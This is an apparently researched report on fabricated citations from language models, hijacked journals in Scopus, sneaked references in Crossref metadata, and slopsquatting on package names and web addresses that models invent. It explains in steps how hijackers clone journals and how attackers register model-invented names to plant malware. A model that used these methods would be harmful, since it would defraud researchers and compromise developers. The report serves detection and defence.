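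An identifier that leads to a real paper is little evidence that the cited work exists until somebody checks that the titles match. A language model without access to a database writes an identifier as a likely sequence of characters. A DOI begins with its publisher's prefix, and many publishers number their articles in a regular pattern, so a made-up ending can easily belong to another paper. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, numbers its tens of millions of records more or less consecutively, so nearly any number in the range leads to a real paper. Topaz and colleagues describe a case in which a model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

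The title can also be invented. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a literature search in which Google's NotebookLM returned an article that doesn't exist, with a DOI that belongs to an unrelated paper.

The opposite error is a real title with false authors. *Testing Our Foundations* cites a real paper from 2023 but gives the wrong year and names three people who didn't write it. Language models often make this error. Topaz and colleagues found that among references with a real title and a working identifier, 97 percent had the right journal and 96 percent had the right year, but only 52 percent had a correct author list. Typically the first author was right and the model had made up the others.

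An author mismatch can also come from an error in the database, so it is a reason to open the original paper. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose titles matched a record in the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, but whose authors did not. In 229 cases the library's data was wrong and the printed paper was right. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 225 had real errors in the author list, most often missing names.

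A title missing from one database may be in another. Topaz and colleagues used OpenAlex, a general index, to recover 548 real works from outside biomedicine. Even a search of several databases can miss a book chapter, a local report or a translated title, and automated reference checkers wrongly flag many real works for reasons like these.

### Fabricated references in medical papers

In an audit published in The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) checked reference identifiers in about 2.5 million biomedical papers dating from January 2023 to February 2026. The papers contain 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a DOI or PubMed number. They counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier led to a different work and its title was in no major database. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated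 references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

The timing points to language models, but the audit doesn't prove that a model wrote any particular reference. Some may come from paper mills (businesses that sell fake studies) or from authors who made them up deliberately.

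These numbers are far lower than Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive. In the Lancet audit, affected papers had 1.4 fabricated references on average, and papers in general had about 50 references. One affected paper in 277 is therefore roughly one fabricated reference in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues put the rate at 27 in 10,000 by August 2025.

Much of the gap probably lies in the 28.5 million references without an identifier, which the Lancet audit didn't check. Publishers often add identifiers by matching references against a database, where an invented work would have no match. The audit also counted only confirmed cases, so its count is best read as a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess that could include real works the databases had missed.

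### Better models, and a literature that still fills with fakes

Newer models do much better on the older tests. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from Walters and Wilder (2023), who asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55 percent of the works it cited were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely cited invented works, but some other models still did.

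Queen and Zou class this finding as expired, meaning the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. With a starting rate of 55 percent, the current rate could still be as high as 11 percent. The best models are well below that, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing them at or near zero. The finding on invented package names has weakened but not expired, which fits the persistent rates in the 2026 package test.

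Fabrication rates were much higher in other tests. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35 percent of their responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10 percent, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21 percent of the references it did give were fabricated.

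The difference probably comes mostly from the task. A model writing a literature review can choose works it knows well, whereas in the second test it had to find support for one particular sentence. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference had itself been fabricated, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name. Asking a model for a citation to go with a paragraph you have already written is closer to the second test.

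Search seems to help a lot. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* found no invented works in its five scored searches or in the reviews that Claude, Codex and NotebookLM wrote. The invented article with the borrowed DOI came from a search that the study excluded from scoring.

The falling rates don't contradict the rise in the published literature. Papers stay in print with their fabricated references, and publication takes months, so the papers of early 2026 often reflect the models of 2025. Many people also keep using older or cheaper models. The number of new fakes depends on how much authors rely on AI as well as on how often it errs:

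$$\text{new fakes} = \text{references written} \times \text{share taken from models} \times \text{models' error rate} \times \text{share nobody removes}$$

If models' error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent while the share of references that authors take from them rises from 2 to 10 percent, as many fake references enter the literature as before. Authors' reliance on AI has grown, and Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 percent of biomedical papers at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

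A small test can also miss an error rate that matters across millions of papers. If a model invents 0.27 percent of its references, the share that Zhao and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers, the chance that a test of 300 references finds no fakes is

$$(1 - 0.0027)^{300} \approx 0.44.$$

A model like this would look perfect in almost half of such tests. If every author used it for every reference, the literature would be about as contaminated as it was in 2025.

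Old fabrications could lead to new ones if models learn them from published papers, but there is little sign of this so far. When Topaz and colleagues gave models the passages that had contained known fabrications, the models usually invented something different, and almost none of the identifiers matched. It is still unclear whether the literature has started to improve, because the Lancet audit ends in February 2026 and Zhao and colleagues' data end earlier.

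### What a successful lookup leaves open

A package can exist and still be the wrong one, as "tabula" is for reading PDFs. Schipper found the same mix-up with "haystack", which is a memory-search tool. The AI framework called Haystack is published as haystack-ai.

The status code also doesn't show whether a package name once hosted malware. When npm removes malware, it can keep the name and replace the package with a harmless placeholder, so a lookup still succeeds. PyPI may return a 404. Churilov found at least 23 names that had once hosted malware and that models still suggest, and 13 of them are now placeholders on npm. A checker has to consult a database of known malicious packages to find this history.

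A working web page on a respectable site may still be fraudulent. Netcraft reports that when the search engine Perplexity was asked for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, it listed a fake one first. The fake was on Google Sites, where anyone can publish, so it would have passed a check that the domain and page exist.

A real paper may not contain what the AI system attributes to it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that every article NotebookLM cited in its review exists, but that the tool altered seven quotations.

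A match in a scholarly database doesn't always mean that the work exists. Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar creates entries marked "[CITATION]" for references it cannot match to a document. Once somebody cites an invented paper, it can get such an entry and then pass a title search. Both the Lancet audit and Zhao and colleagues used Google Scholar to confirm titles, so they may have counted some invented works as real. An AI system that searches the web can also find one of these entries and cite the invented paper again.

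## How impostor journals and false records entered scholarly databases

Google Scholar creates its "[CITATION]" entries automatically, so invented works get in. Fraudsters have also got websites and papers into Scopus, mostly by posing as journals it had already accepted. Scopus should be harder to get into, because its owner, the publisher Elsevier, has an expert board to help keep out bad journals. Many universities and government agencies encourage or even pay researchers to publish in the journals Scopus lists.

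### How a journal is hijacked

Hijackers start by choosing a real journal that outsiders don't know well. Anna Abalkina, a social scientist at the Free University of Berlin, has tracked these frauds since 2020. Her *Journal hijacking* finds that the usual victims are small specialist journals, trade journals, journals in local languages and journals that appear only in print. Print-only journals are especially good targets because the fake website is the only one anybody can find. Retraction Watch's *How many times can a journal be hijacked?* adds that hijackers prefer journals already listed in Scopus or Web of Science, a competing index. Several groups may copy the same journal, and the Seybold Journal has had five clones.

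Next, the hijacker copies the journal's title and its ISSN, the eight-digit number that identifies a periodical. The simplest way to get a web address for the clone is to register a domain that resembles the real one. In 2024 somebody did this to 13 journals from Elsevier, Springer and other publishers, with pages identical to the originals except for the address.

Taking over a journal's own expired domain works even better, because existing links then lead to the clone. The Russian Law Journal had ceased publication when a fraudulent publisher registered its old domain, opened a site under its name and accepted hundreds of papers on all sorts of subjects, which Web of Science indexed. Retraction Watch's *Three journals’ web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions* describes another case, in which the expired domain of the Journal of Academic Leadership was on sale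 for $3,000 in December 2021. Someone had bought it by March 2022, and a fake journal appeared there. Scopus had listed that address as the journal's homepage and later removed the address.

A journal without back issues looks suspicious, so the hijacker may fill an archive with articles copied from other clones or written by AI. Many of these articles are behind a paywall, probably because the full texts don't exist. Marketing emails and paper mills then bring in authors, who pay about $25 to $1,000 to have their papers accepted within days, without peer review. Abalkina estimates that a clone with papers in Scopus could earn more than $1 million in several months.

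The hijacker gets that far only if the index links to the clone's website or adds the clone's papers to the real journal's profile. An author who then tries to verify the journal will find that most details appear correct.

| What an outsider checks | What they find at a clone |
|---|---|
| Title and ISSN | Exact copies, which match the official register |
| Editorial board | Real editors' names, or invented ones |
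| Back issues | Titles taken from other clones or written by AI |
| DOIs | Fake numbers, or real DOIs that the hijacker registered |
| Scopus listing | A valid listing that belongs to the real journal |
| Homepage link in an index | Sometimes a link to the clone itself |

The ISSN rarely distinguishes a cloned journal from the real one. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, 2026) examined 455 entries in the Hijacked Journal Checker, a public list that Abalkina compiles with Retraction Watch, a news site about scientific misconduct. The clone used exactly the real journal's ISSN in 370 cases, and the numbers overlapped in 65 more. The list gave no ISSN for 14 clones, and only six had a different one. Comparing ISSNs would therefore expose about 1 percent of the clones with a listed ISSN.

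Resolving a DOI has the same weakness when the hijacker registered the DOI. The title, authors and journal in the record will match the reference because the hijacker supplied both the paper and the record, so a checker built to catch references that a language model made up would pass the reference.

### Clones in Scopus

Abalkina (2024), in *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, identified at least 67 hijacked journals that had entered Scopus since 2013. Scopus had indexed unauthorised papers for 44 of them, and the profiles of 34 linked to the clone instead of the real journal. Eleven had both problems. In September 2023, 41 of the 67 were still corrupting the data of real journals.

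Abalkina searched Scopus for 321 hijacked journals from three lists and found 67 of them, about one in five, according to a Science news report that Heins (2023) reposts in *Leading scholarly database listed hundreds of papers from ‘hijacked’ journals*. This share doesn't measure how often Scopus misses clones, because some hijackers may never have tried to get in, and people often discover a clone only when its papers turn up in an index. Abalkina could not determine how half of the 67 got in.

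The 67 journals are a tiny share of the more than 26,000 active ones that Scopus covers, but the unauthorised papers were very unevenly distributed across countries. Retraction Watch's *How hijacked journals keep fooling one of the world’s leading databases* (2021) reports that in the first four and a half months of 2021, clones accounted for 41.5 percent of the papers that Scopus indexed from Uzbekistan, 8.4 percent of those from Iraq and 1.5 percent of those from India. An official in Uzbekistan who used Scopus to judge researchers in those months would have relied on a database in which about two in five local papers came from fraudulent journals.

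Reporting a cloned journal did not reliably remove its papers from Scopus. Mohammed Al-Amr, a mathematician at the University of Mosul, told Scopus about a fake paper in its profile of the Transylvanian Review. Scopus apologised and removed the paper within days, but Al-Amr (2020), in *How did content from a hijacked journal end up*, found that many others from 2017 and earlier remained. In a post for Retraction Watch, Abalkina describes setting an alert in 2021 for the Hong Kong Journal of Social Sciences, which hijackers had already copied. Three notices later arrived listing a dozen new papers, all from the clone. By then Scopus probably held more than 55 of the clone's papers.

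Abalkina found that unauthorised papers had spread from Scopus to databases that import its records, including ORCID, a registry of researchers and their publications, and the World Health Organization's library of research on COVID-19. The WHO library held more than 318,000 papers, drawn from Scopus, Web of Science, the medical database Medline and other sources. Retraction Watch's *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board*, which collects several of Abalkina's posts, puts the number from hijacked journals in the hundreds. That is a small fraction, but doctors and officials had reason to trust the library during a pandemic. One study that Abalkina cites found plagiarism in 66 percent of a sample of papers from hijacked journals.

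Copying between databases also makes it easy to overestimate the evidence that a paper is genuine. Suppose that a listing in one database multiplies the odds that the paper is genuine by 5. Listings in three databases that each made their own checks would multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. If two of the databases copied the record from the third, the three listings would multiply the odds only by 5. An overseer who finds a paper in several databases therefore needs to know where each got its record.

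### What Elsevier fixed by deleting the links

After Abalkina's study, Elsevier first removed 13 homepage links from Scopus, then in December 2023 deleted the homepage links of every journal. The second step dealt with the bad links in all 34 affected profiles, and a hijacker who buys an expired domain no longer gets a Scopus link with it.

Deleting the links also removed the correct ones. Authors now have to find a journal's real website elsewhere, and Abalkina notes that clones often appear among the top search results. Thomas Jefferson University's *Scopus Addresses Hijacked Journal Sites* advises readers to follow the "view at publisher" links of individual articles, which use DOIs. This works for genuine articles, but if an article came from the clone and the hijacker registered its DOI, the link leads to the clone.

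Unauthorised papers were a separate problem and affected more journals than bad links did. Elsevier did make progress. In a 2024 conference talk, also titled *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, Abalkina reported that nine hijacked journals were still in Scopus that May. She also complained that Scopus deletes unauthorised papers without documenting it. A reader who later finds a reference to one of them can't tell from Scopus why it is gone. New clones also kept getting into Scopus after the bad links had disappeared.

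Some fraudulent journals don't impersonate a real one. In July 2024 Scopus indexed a journal called Science of Law, whose three listed editors had no Scopus profiles and did not appear in the directories of their supposed universities. Its archive was also fake. After Retraction Watch asked about the journal, Elsevier said it would remove it. Anyone could have searched for the editors' names before the journal was accepted, which suggests that at least some of what Scopus indexes gets in because nobody made a fairly simple check.

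### How investigators find clones

Abalkina's most productive method is to compare journals' back issues. Hijackers who run dozens of sites often fill them with the same articles, so when two supposedly unrelated journals list identical papers, at least one of the archives must be false. According to Retraction Watch, this method exposed more than 60 web domains.

Sites in a network of hijacked journals often share a template, so a new site with a familiar layout is worth checking. Investigators also watch for a sudden rise in a journal's indexed papers over a few months, since a hijacker earns more by accepting more papers. They check citations because papers in a cloned journal tend to cite and be cited by work outside the journal's field. These signs aren't proof, because a real journal can change owners and expand, and small publishers often buy the same cheap website design.

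Someone checking a single reference can't use most of these methods, because the evidence is a pattern across sites that even a careful reading of one paper won't reveal. Comparing archives requires the contents of many journals, template matching requires a collection of known clones, and plotting a growth curve requires months of publication counts.

The main exception is an off-topic paper, which a reviewer could notice from the reference alone. The clone of Annals of the Romanian Society for Cell Biology was discovered through an article it published about the Soviet Union's war against Germany, though the journal supposedly covers biochemistry and genetics. But the clone also accepts papers that fit the journal's subject, and those look normal.

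A few other checks work on a single journal or paper. Real DOIs always start with 10, so a reader can tell without looking anything up that a number starting with 12, 16 or 20 is fake. The domain's WHOIS record may show that a supposedly old journal has had its website for only a few months. But real journals also move to new domains. When the translation journal Linguistica Antverpiensia changed its title and domain, hijackers registered the old address and used the old name, so the site at the original address was the fake. If the clone has real DOIs, the ISSN Portal and Crossref, the main agency that registers DOIs for scholarly works, may show that the publisher behind them is not the journal's own.

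Most of these checks also require the overseer to know which website the paper came from, and a reference often doesn't give one. It gives a journal name, volume and page numbers, and the clone uses the same name as the real journal. It is safer to find the real journal independently and check whether its table of contents lists the article. For a print-only journal, that may mean asking a librarian or the editor.

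### The Hijacked Journal Checker and the delay in any list

Looking up a website in a list of known clones is much quicker. One such list, the Hijacked Journal Checker, started in May 2022 with just over 100 entries, had 236 in December 2023 and passed 400 in December 2025. Abalkina told Retraction Watch that the list was growing by 70 to 80 hijacked journals a year. Readers report suspected clones, and Abalkina reviews each one before adding it. Some of the increase may be because more people are looking for clones.

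A clone can operate for some time before anybody reports it. If new clones appear at a steady rate $\lambda$ and each takes an average time $T$ to reach the list, the number missing from it at any moment is about

$$\text{unlisted clones} = \lambda T.$$

Nobody seems to have measured the average delay, $T$. If it were six months, with 75 new clones a year, about 38 clones would not yet be on the list. The real number would be higher, because the 75 include only clones that somebody eventually found.

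Hijackers also take advantage of the delay. Abalkina describes operators who open a clone, collect fees until somebody exposes it, and then abandon the address. The listing comes too late to help most of the authors who paid. The Checker still keeps expired sites on its list because their papers remain in reference lists and somebody may later need to explain them. Listing a clone doesn't close it, either. Springer's lawyers have shut clones down quickly, but Abalkina reported a copy of Elsevier's Journal of Informetrics and found it still running.

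Users of the Checker have to match the exact web address, because matching the title alone would flag the real journal as well as its clone. Sometimes the investigators can't tell which journal is authentic, because the site being copied may itself be a clone. In those cases, the Checker lists the authentic journal as unidentified.

### When lists disagree or match the wrong journal

Florath used software to check the 8.7 million references cited in 167,727 papers posted on arXiv in 2025 against lists of suspect journals. The study is mainly about predatory journals, which charge authors fees without providing the promised quality checks but usually operate under their own names. Florath's program, Aletheia-Probe, combines nine lists of suspect journals and publishers with eight lists of accepted ones and three databases of publication records. Each source counts for or against a journal,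 weighted by confidence in the match. The program labels a journal predatory only if it appears on at least one suspect list and the weighted evidence against it exceeds the evidence in its favour.

The program gave that verdict to only 0.051 percent of the references it could classify, though 1.15 percent of the papers had at least one such reference. Florath does not call this the true rate, partly because the program could not classify about a quarter of all references. Most of the paper discusses what can go wrong.

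To see how well the lists agreed, Florath took the references that matched each list and checked whether they would still be classified as predatory using only the other sources.

| List | References matched | Still predatory without the list's own vote |
|---|---|---|
| KSCIEN publishers | 102 | 98.0% |
| Beall's List | 2,320 | 63.6% |
| Algerian national list | 4,125 | 19.8% |
| KSCIEN conferences | 53 | 0% |

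Two other small lists also scored zero. A low score doesn't prove a list wrong, because it may be the only one to include a particular bad journal, and a high score may reflect copying between lists. But a reviewer who consulted only the Algerian list would flag many references that would pass a check against the other sources combined.

One hijacked title accounts for a large part of that disagreement. The Journal of Scientific Computing is a respectable Springer journal, and 1,719 references to it matched the Algerian list. The list's entry gives the address of a different website. An archived copy of that site shows the same title with another ISSN, and Florath considers the site a clone. All 1,719 references have an ISSN or DOI that leads to the real journal. The list was apparently right about the clone, but matching by name wrongly flagged the real journal. At least seven other sources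 outvoted the list in this case, so the program's final verdict was correct.

Florath went back to the 2,723 references that the program had first labelled predatory and compared their ISSNs with those of the records behind the votes. In 534 cases, or 19.6 percent, the evidence belonged to a different journal. This probably understates the problem, since half of the references had no ISSN to compare. Among those that did, the share was 39.4 percent. However, 488 of the mismatches are inferred, because the suspect record had no ISSN and the program found the cited ISSN on a separate record with the same name.

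After removing the false matches, Florath had 2,197 references left and could confirm the journal's identity for only 33. The others may be correct, but most lack an ISSN, so nobody can tell from the reference whether the evidence belongs to the journal the author meant. Florath decided not to publish the list of journals because it would look more precise than it is.

The nine suspect lists also had matching entries for only 53.4 percent of the clones in the Hijacked Journal Checker. A reference checker that relied on these lists could miss nearly half of the known clones and flag some of the journals that hijackers had copied.

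### References that exist only in the database

A database can also hold false information about a real paper. In May 2022 a group of researchers noticed an article that had been online for less than two months and already had 107 citations but only 62 downloads. Google Scholar showed no citations. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2023), in *Sneaked references*, opened the papers that supposedly cited the article and found that they did not mention it.

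The false citations were in the records that the publisher had sent to Crossref. When a publisher registers a DOI, it can include the paper's reference list, and other services use these lists to count citations. Crossref states that it does not "curate or clean up the metadata in any way". Somebody had added references to the records without changing the papers, so readers of the papers would not have seen them. Besançon and colleagues call these *sneaked references*.

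They then examined three journals from the same publisher, Technoscience Academy, and compared the number of references on each article's web page with the number in its Crossref record:

$$\delta = \text{references registered} - \text{references in the article}$$

A positive $\delta$ means that the record contains references the article lacks. This was true of 230 of the 3,506 articles. Their records held 5,978 surplus references, 9 percent of all registered references. The method can miss cases, because a record that has lost ten real references and gained ten false ones gives $\delta = 0$. It also flags innocent mistakes. One article's list of 150 references appeared twice in its record, and another's list of 27 appeared four times. Together, these two account for 231 of the surplus references.

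Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the extra references, because they mostly benefited two researchers and a handful of journals. *Improper legitimization of hijacked journals through citations* (Abalkina, Cabanac and colleagues, 2022) had already identified two of those journals as clones. False citations make a hijacked journal look better established than it is, both to people and to any software that ranks papers by citation count.

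One article shows how little comparing databases can help. It has seven references, but its Crossref record had 47, the seven real ones and 40 others. Dimensions, a citation database that uses Crossref's data, had 13, all false. Someone comparing the two would have seen that they disagreed, and might reasonably have preferred the shorter list, which was worse. The only way to find out what the article cited was to open it.

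In a much larger case in 2024, a three-month-old article had 237 citations, nearly all from the journal that had published it, the International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, found 80,205 sneaked references in the records of 2,782 of the journal's articles, all to the journal itself. The first appeared in March 2024, one per article, and by October some records had 71. One article received at least 6,059 false citations. Dimensions credited it with about 1,700 citations and OpenAlex with about 1,800, so many of the false ones had entered both databases.

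Counting references worked less well this time because the researchers extracted the lists from PDFs with software that sometimes skips entries. Skipped entries made the registered lists look too long, so counting overestimated the total by 7 percent. A better method was to search the article's full text for the passage most similar to each registered reference and score the match from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a reference as sneaked if no passage scored 60 or more. They found 80,909 this way, close to the 80,205 they found by comparing the ends of the two lists. That comparison would be easy to evade because it depended on knowing that the false references came last and all pointed to one journal.

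The researchers also tried counting references in 47 million documents. About 4.2 million had noticeably fewer references in the PDF than in Crossref, far too many for fraud to explain. The software had missed real entries, and some papers put part of their reference list in a supplementary file. Nobody yet knows how common sneaked references are.

Surplus references are also weak evidence of motive. In the International Journal of Laser Dentistry, every record had exactly 155 references. The article's own came first, and the rest were left over from a fixed list that somebody had apparently reused each time, pasting the new references over the beginning. In the larger case, Crossref asked the publisher for an explanation in November 2024, concluded from the replies that the manipulation was intentional, and began revoking the publisher's membership.

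## Impostor packages and web addresses

A journal hijacker has to find a suitable journal, copy it and get the copy into an index. Impersonating a package that a language model invented takes much less work, because there is no original to copy and registering the name is free. Once somebody registers the name, checking that the package exists no longer helps, and the overseer has to find out who is behind it.

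### How an invented name becomes an impostor

A slopsquatter asks models ordinary programming questions, collects the package names they invent, uploads malware under some of those names and waits for a model to suggest one to somebody else. The attacker does not need to contact the victim or tamper with the model.

The attack depends on models repeating themselves and each other. Churilov compared five models in pairs, and on average 22 percent of the names that either model in a pair invented were invented by both. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) examined skills, the instruction files that agents load to learn a task. It confirmed 5,669 different invented skill names, about 93 percent of which appeared in only one of the setups it tested. But a few names came up repeatedly. In one ranking, registering the 25 most common names would have intercepted 63 percent of the invented recommendations,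 and registering 50 would have intercepted 96 percent. An attacker therefore needs to register only a few names, though a defender could also block or reserve a short list of them.

Slopsquatting resembles two older attacks. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a popular package's and waits for someone to mistype the real name. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's private package.

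Both older attacks imitate an existing package, which gives defenders something to compare against. They can check whether a package's name is nearly identical to a popular one, or set the package manager to fetch privately named packages only from the private registry. An invented name may have no such counterpart. For example, react-codeshift is five single-character edits from react-codemod and six from jscodeshift, so a detector that looks for popular names within two edits would miss it.

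Attackers can't register every invented name. On npm, only the owner of the @ember prefix, or scope, can publish a package named @ember/service. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names. Churilov sent PyPI's security staff and the security company Socket an earlier list of 127 names that all five models had invented. Their reviews left 53 that an outsider could register. Bar Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024) reports similar limits for Go and Microsoft's .NET. Package names in Go include the address where the code is hosted, which somebody often owns already. The .NET registry reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" and "Google".

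### Two names that researchers registered first

The upload that Eriksen identified as the source of the name react-codeshift added 47 AI-written skills to a public project, with no sign that a person had reviewed them. About 100 of the 237 repositories that repeated the name are direct copies of the project, with the file containing the name in its original place. One user copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project. The count shows how readily people copy such files, but it doesn't measure how often models invent this name.

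Eriksen reports that a newly registered name of this kind normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and services that mirror the registry, and then none. The placeholder for react-codeshift got about 74 on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Eriksen thinks agents were behind those 12 later downloads, which is plausible because they depart from the usual pattern, but downloads by curious people would look the same in the counts.

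The other case involved far more downloads and a less certain cause. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, offers a command-line tool called huggingface-cli. Users get it by installing the package huggingface_hub with an optional extra, but models repeatedly gave the command "pip install huggingface-cli", although PyPI had no package of that name. Lanyado registered the name and uploaded an empty package, along with a dummy package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from scanners. After three months, Lanyado counted more than 30,000 genuine downloads of huggingface-cli. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a project from Alibaba, included the wrong command.

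*Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and adds that it isn't clear whether AI-generated advice caused them. People could easily make this mistake without AI advice, because the command is called huggingface-cli and many packages share a name with their command. Ordinary documentation contains similar errors. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the instructions for MikroORM, a database library, and finding that they named an npm package nobody had published.

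AI clearly caused the react-codeshift error, which led to about a dozen suspicious downloads. The huggingface-cli package had thousands of downloads, which AI may or may not have caused. Neither case did any harm, because researchers had registered both names.

### How often strangers register invented names

Churilov registered none of the 2,282 invented names and watched whether other people would. In about six months, others registered 25 of them, or 1.1 percent. Half of the registrations of unpublished names came within 89 days, and the earliest came after 13 days.

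Besides the package npm removed as malware, one is a placeholder whose publisher says it reserves the name, and another is empty. The remaining 22 contain uninspected files, so the number of malicious packages could be from 1 to 23.

Registering a name that a model invented is weak evidence of malicious intent. Some researchers reserve such names, and a developer might choose one for a genuine project without knowing that a model had invented it, since models tend to invent names that sound like useful software.

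Churilov's study also tested, by accident, whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. On 29 April 2026, Churilov gave PyPI and Socket, in confidence, a list of the names that all five models had invented. The next day, Churilov mistakenly put the list in a public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. Some of the names also appeared in early versions of the paper. Before checking the registries, Churilov wrote down a plan to compare the published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched for length and frequency.

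| Comparison | Published names registered | Unpublished names registered |
|---|---|---|
| Matched names | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 |
| All names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |

Publication had no detectable effect, but the study could have detected only a very large one. Churilov calculates that with groups of this size, publication would have had to raise the registration rate from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If publication had tripled the rate, about three of the 104 published names would have been registered instead of one, and chance could easily account for that difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the matched names excludes increases above 2.5 percentage points, but an increase of that size would still more than triple a rate of 1.1 percent.

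The list also got little attention. Twenty people or programs downloaded an archived copy, and one outsider copied the repository. Outsiders could not have registered many of the names on it. So the result doesn't show that publishing a list of registrable names somewhere prominent would be safe.

Churilov's count of 25 leaves out at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware before the test began. Another 15 suggested names belong to packages that had been withdrawn from npm, and two of those also have malware records. A database of malicious packages covers such histories, but it can't identify a malicious package that nobody has reported yet.

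### Invented web addresses

Unit 42 looked for the same problem in web addresses. Its software wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, asking for pages such as a company's billing portal or administrative dashboard, and sent them to two models at three randomness settings. The answers contained 2.1 million different addresses. Threat-intelligence systems flagged 13,229 of them, or 0.61 percent, as malicious. They flagged another 1.9 percent as risky, a group that includes parked domains and pages with too little content to judge.

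These rates don't reflect what an ordinary user would encounter. Unit 42 designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. Both models were small, cheap versions released in the first half of 2025. Unit 42's parent company sells web filters. Like Netcraft's study of login pages, this study counts each distinct address once, regardless of how often the models gave it.

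Models can repeat scam addresses from their training data, so some of the malicious addresses may not be invented. In *Scam2Prompt* (2025), four production models all generated the same 2,029 malicious domains. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, overlapped even more, which the study attributes to similar training data. A scam domain old enough to be in the training data is probably on blocklists already, unlike one that an attacker registered yesterday.

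A further 809,455 addresses, 37 percent of the total, led nowhere. Unit 42 sorted them by which part was missing.

| Missing part | Share of dead addresses | Who could create it |
|---|---|---|
| A page on a registered domain | 49.7% | The site's owner |
| A subdomain of a registered domain | 39.5% | The domain's owner |
| The domain itself | 10.8% | Anyone |

Unit 42 says the dead addresses reduce to about 250,000 unregistered domains. This doesn't fit its own breakdown, because 10.8 percent of 809,455 is about 87,000 addresses, which can't contain more than that many different domains. Either many of the "subdomains" belong to unregistered domains, or the 250,000 figure includes domains that somebody already owns. Even tens of thousands of unregistered domains would be plenty for an attacker.

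Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains and reports that this gave 18 to 51 days' warning before attackers registered some of them. On 8 March 2026, for example, the models produced addresses on a domain resembling a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March somebody registered the domain and put up a fake shop that collected card details and one-time passwords. Another fake postal site, which offered a malicious Android app, appeared 51 days after the models first produced its domain.

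Unit 42 concludes that attackers and models reach the same names through the same process, but its evidence is weak. The files behind the fake shop show that its maker used an AI coding assistant to build the site, but not that an AI system suggested the domain. Other domains in the study consist of a brand followed by "login" or "business", which fraudsters could easily think of themselves. In one case, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it.

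Unit 42 also doesn't say how many domains on the watch list later went to harmless owners, so nobody can calculate the precision of its warnings. It doesn't identify a victim who reached one of these sites through an AI system's answer, either. The study does show that a long list of plausible names will include some that criminals later use.

Such a domain is hard to block at first because blocklists rely on reports and reputation scores rely on a record of past behaviour. An attacker can delay both by showing a harmless page to automated scanners and the fake one to people.

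A domain's lack of history is still informative, because banks rarely move their login page to a domain registered last week. A filter that compares a domain with those the bank is known to own will stop a new fake that a list of known bad domains would miss. Unit 42's system makes a similar comparison, checking the registration date, owner, registrar and name servers against the brand's usual pattern.

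### Identity checks on packages

A registry can supply a package's age, list of releases and description, usually its author, and often a link to its source code. Download counts are also available, as is a measure of how close the package's name is to the nearest popular one. Several detectors combine these signals, and their results show how hard it is to separate impostors from ordinary small projects.

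Raj and Sahu built a detector with two layers. The first checks whether the name exists on PyPI and, if it doesn't, looks it up in a table that matches import names to packages, such as cv2 to opencv-python. The second examines packages that exist, using features of the name and two facts from the registry. Because the detector uses the table only for missing names, the second layer would still examine a package that an attacker registered as "cv2".

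This precaution probably causes many false alarms. Of the detector's 179 flags, 90 were for names that exist on PyPI, which Raj and Sahu describe as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But 54 of those 90 flags were for the correct import names of well-known packages. Pillow's import name, "pil", accounted for 36 of them, and faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage accounted for the other 18.

Code that imports one of them is fine if the right package is installed. It becomes dangerous when a person or agent sees the import and runs "pip install pil". Raj and Sahu's detector reads both imports and install commands. The published counts don't separate the two, so they don't show how many of the 90 flags were for real impostors.

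The second layer uses a random forest, a classifier that combines 400 decision trees, but a one-line rule based on the two registry facts did just as well. One of those facts, the number of maintainers, is nearly always zero in live use because it isn't available through PyPI's public interface, so the main evidence is the link to GitHub. New genuine packages often lack this link, and Raj and Sahu did not test what happens when an attacker adds one.

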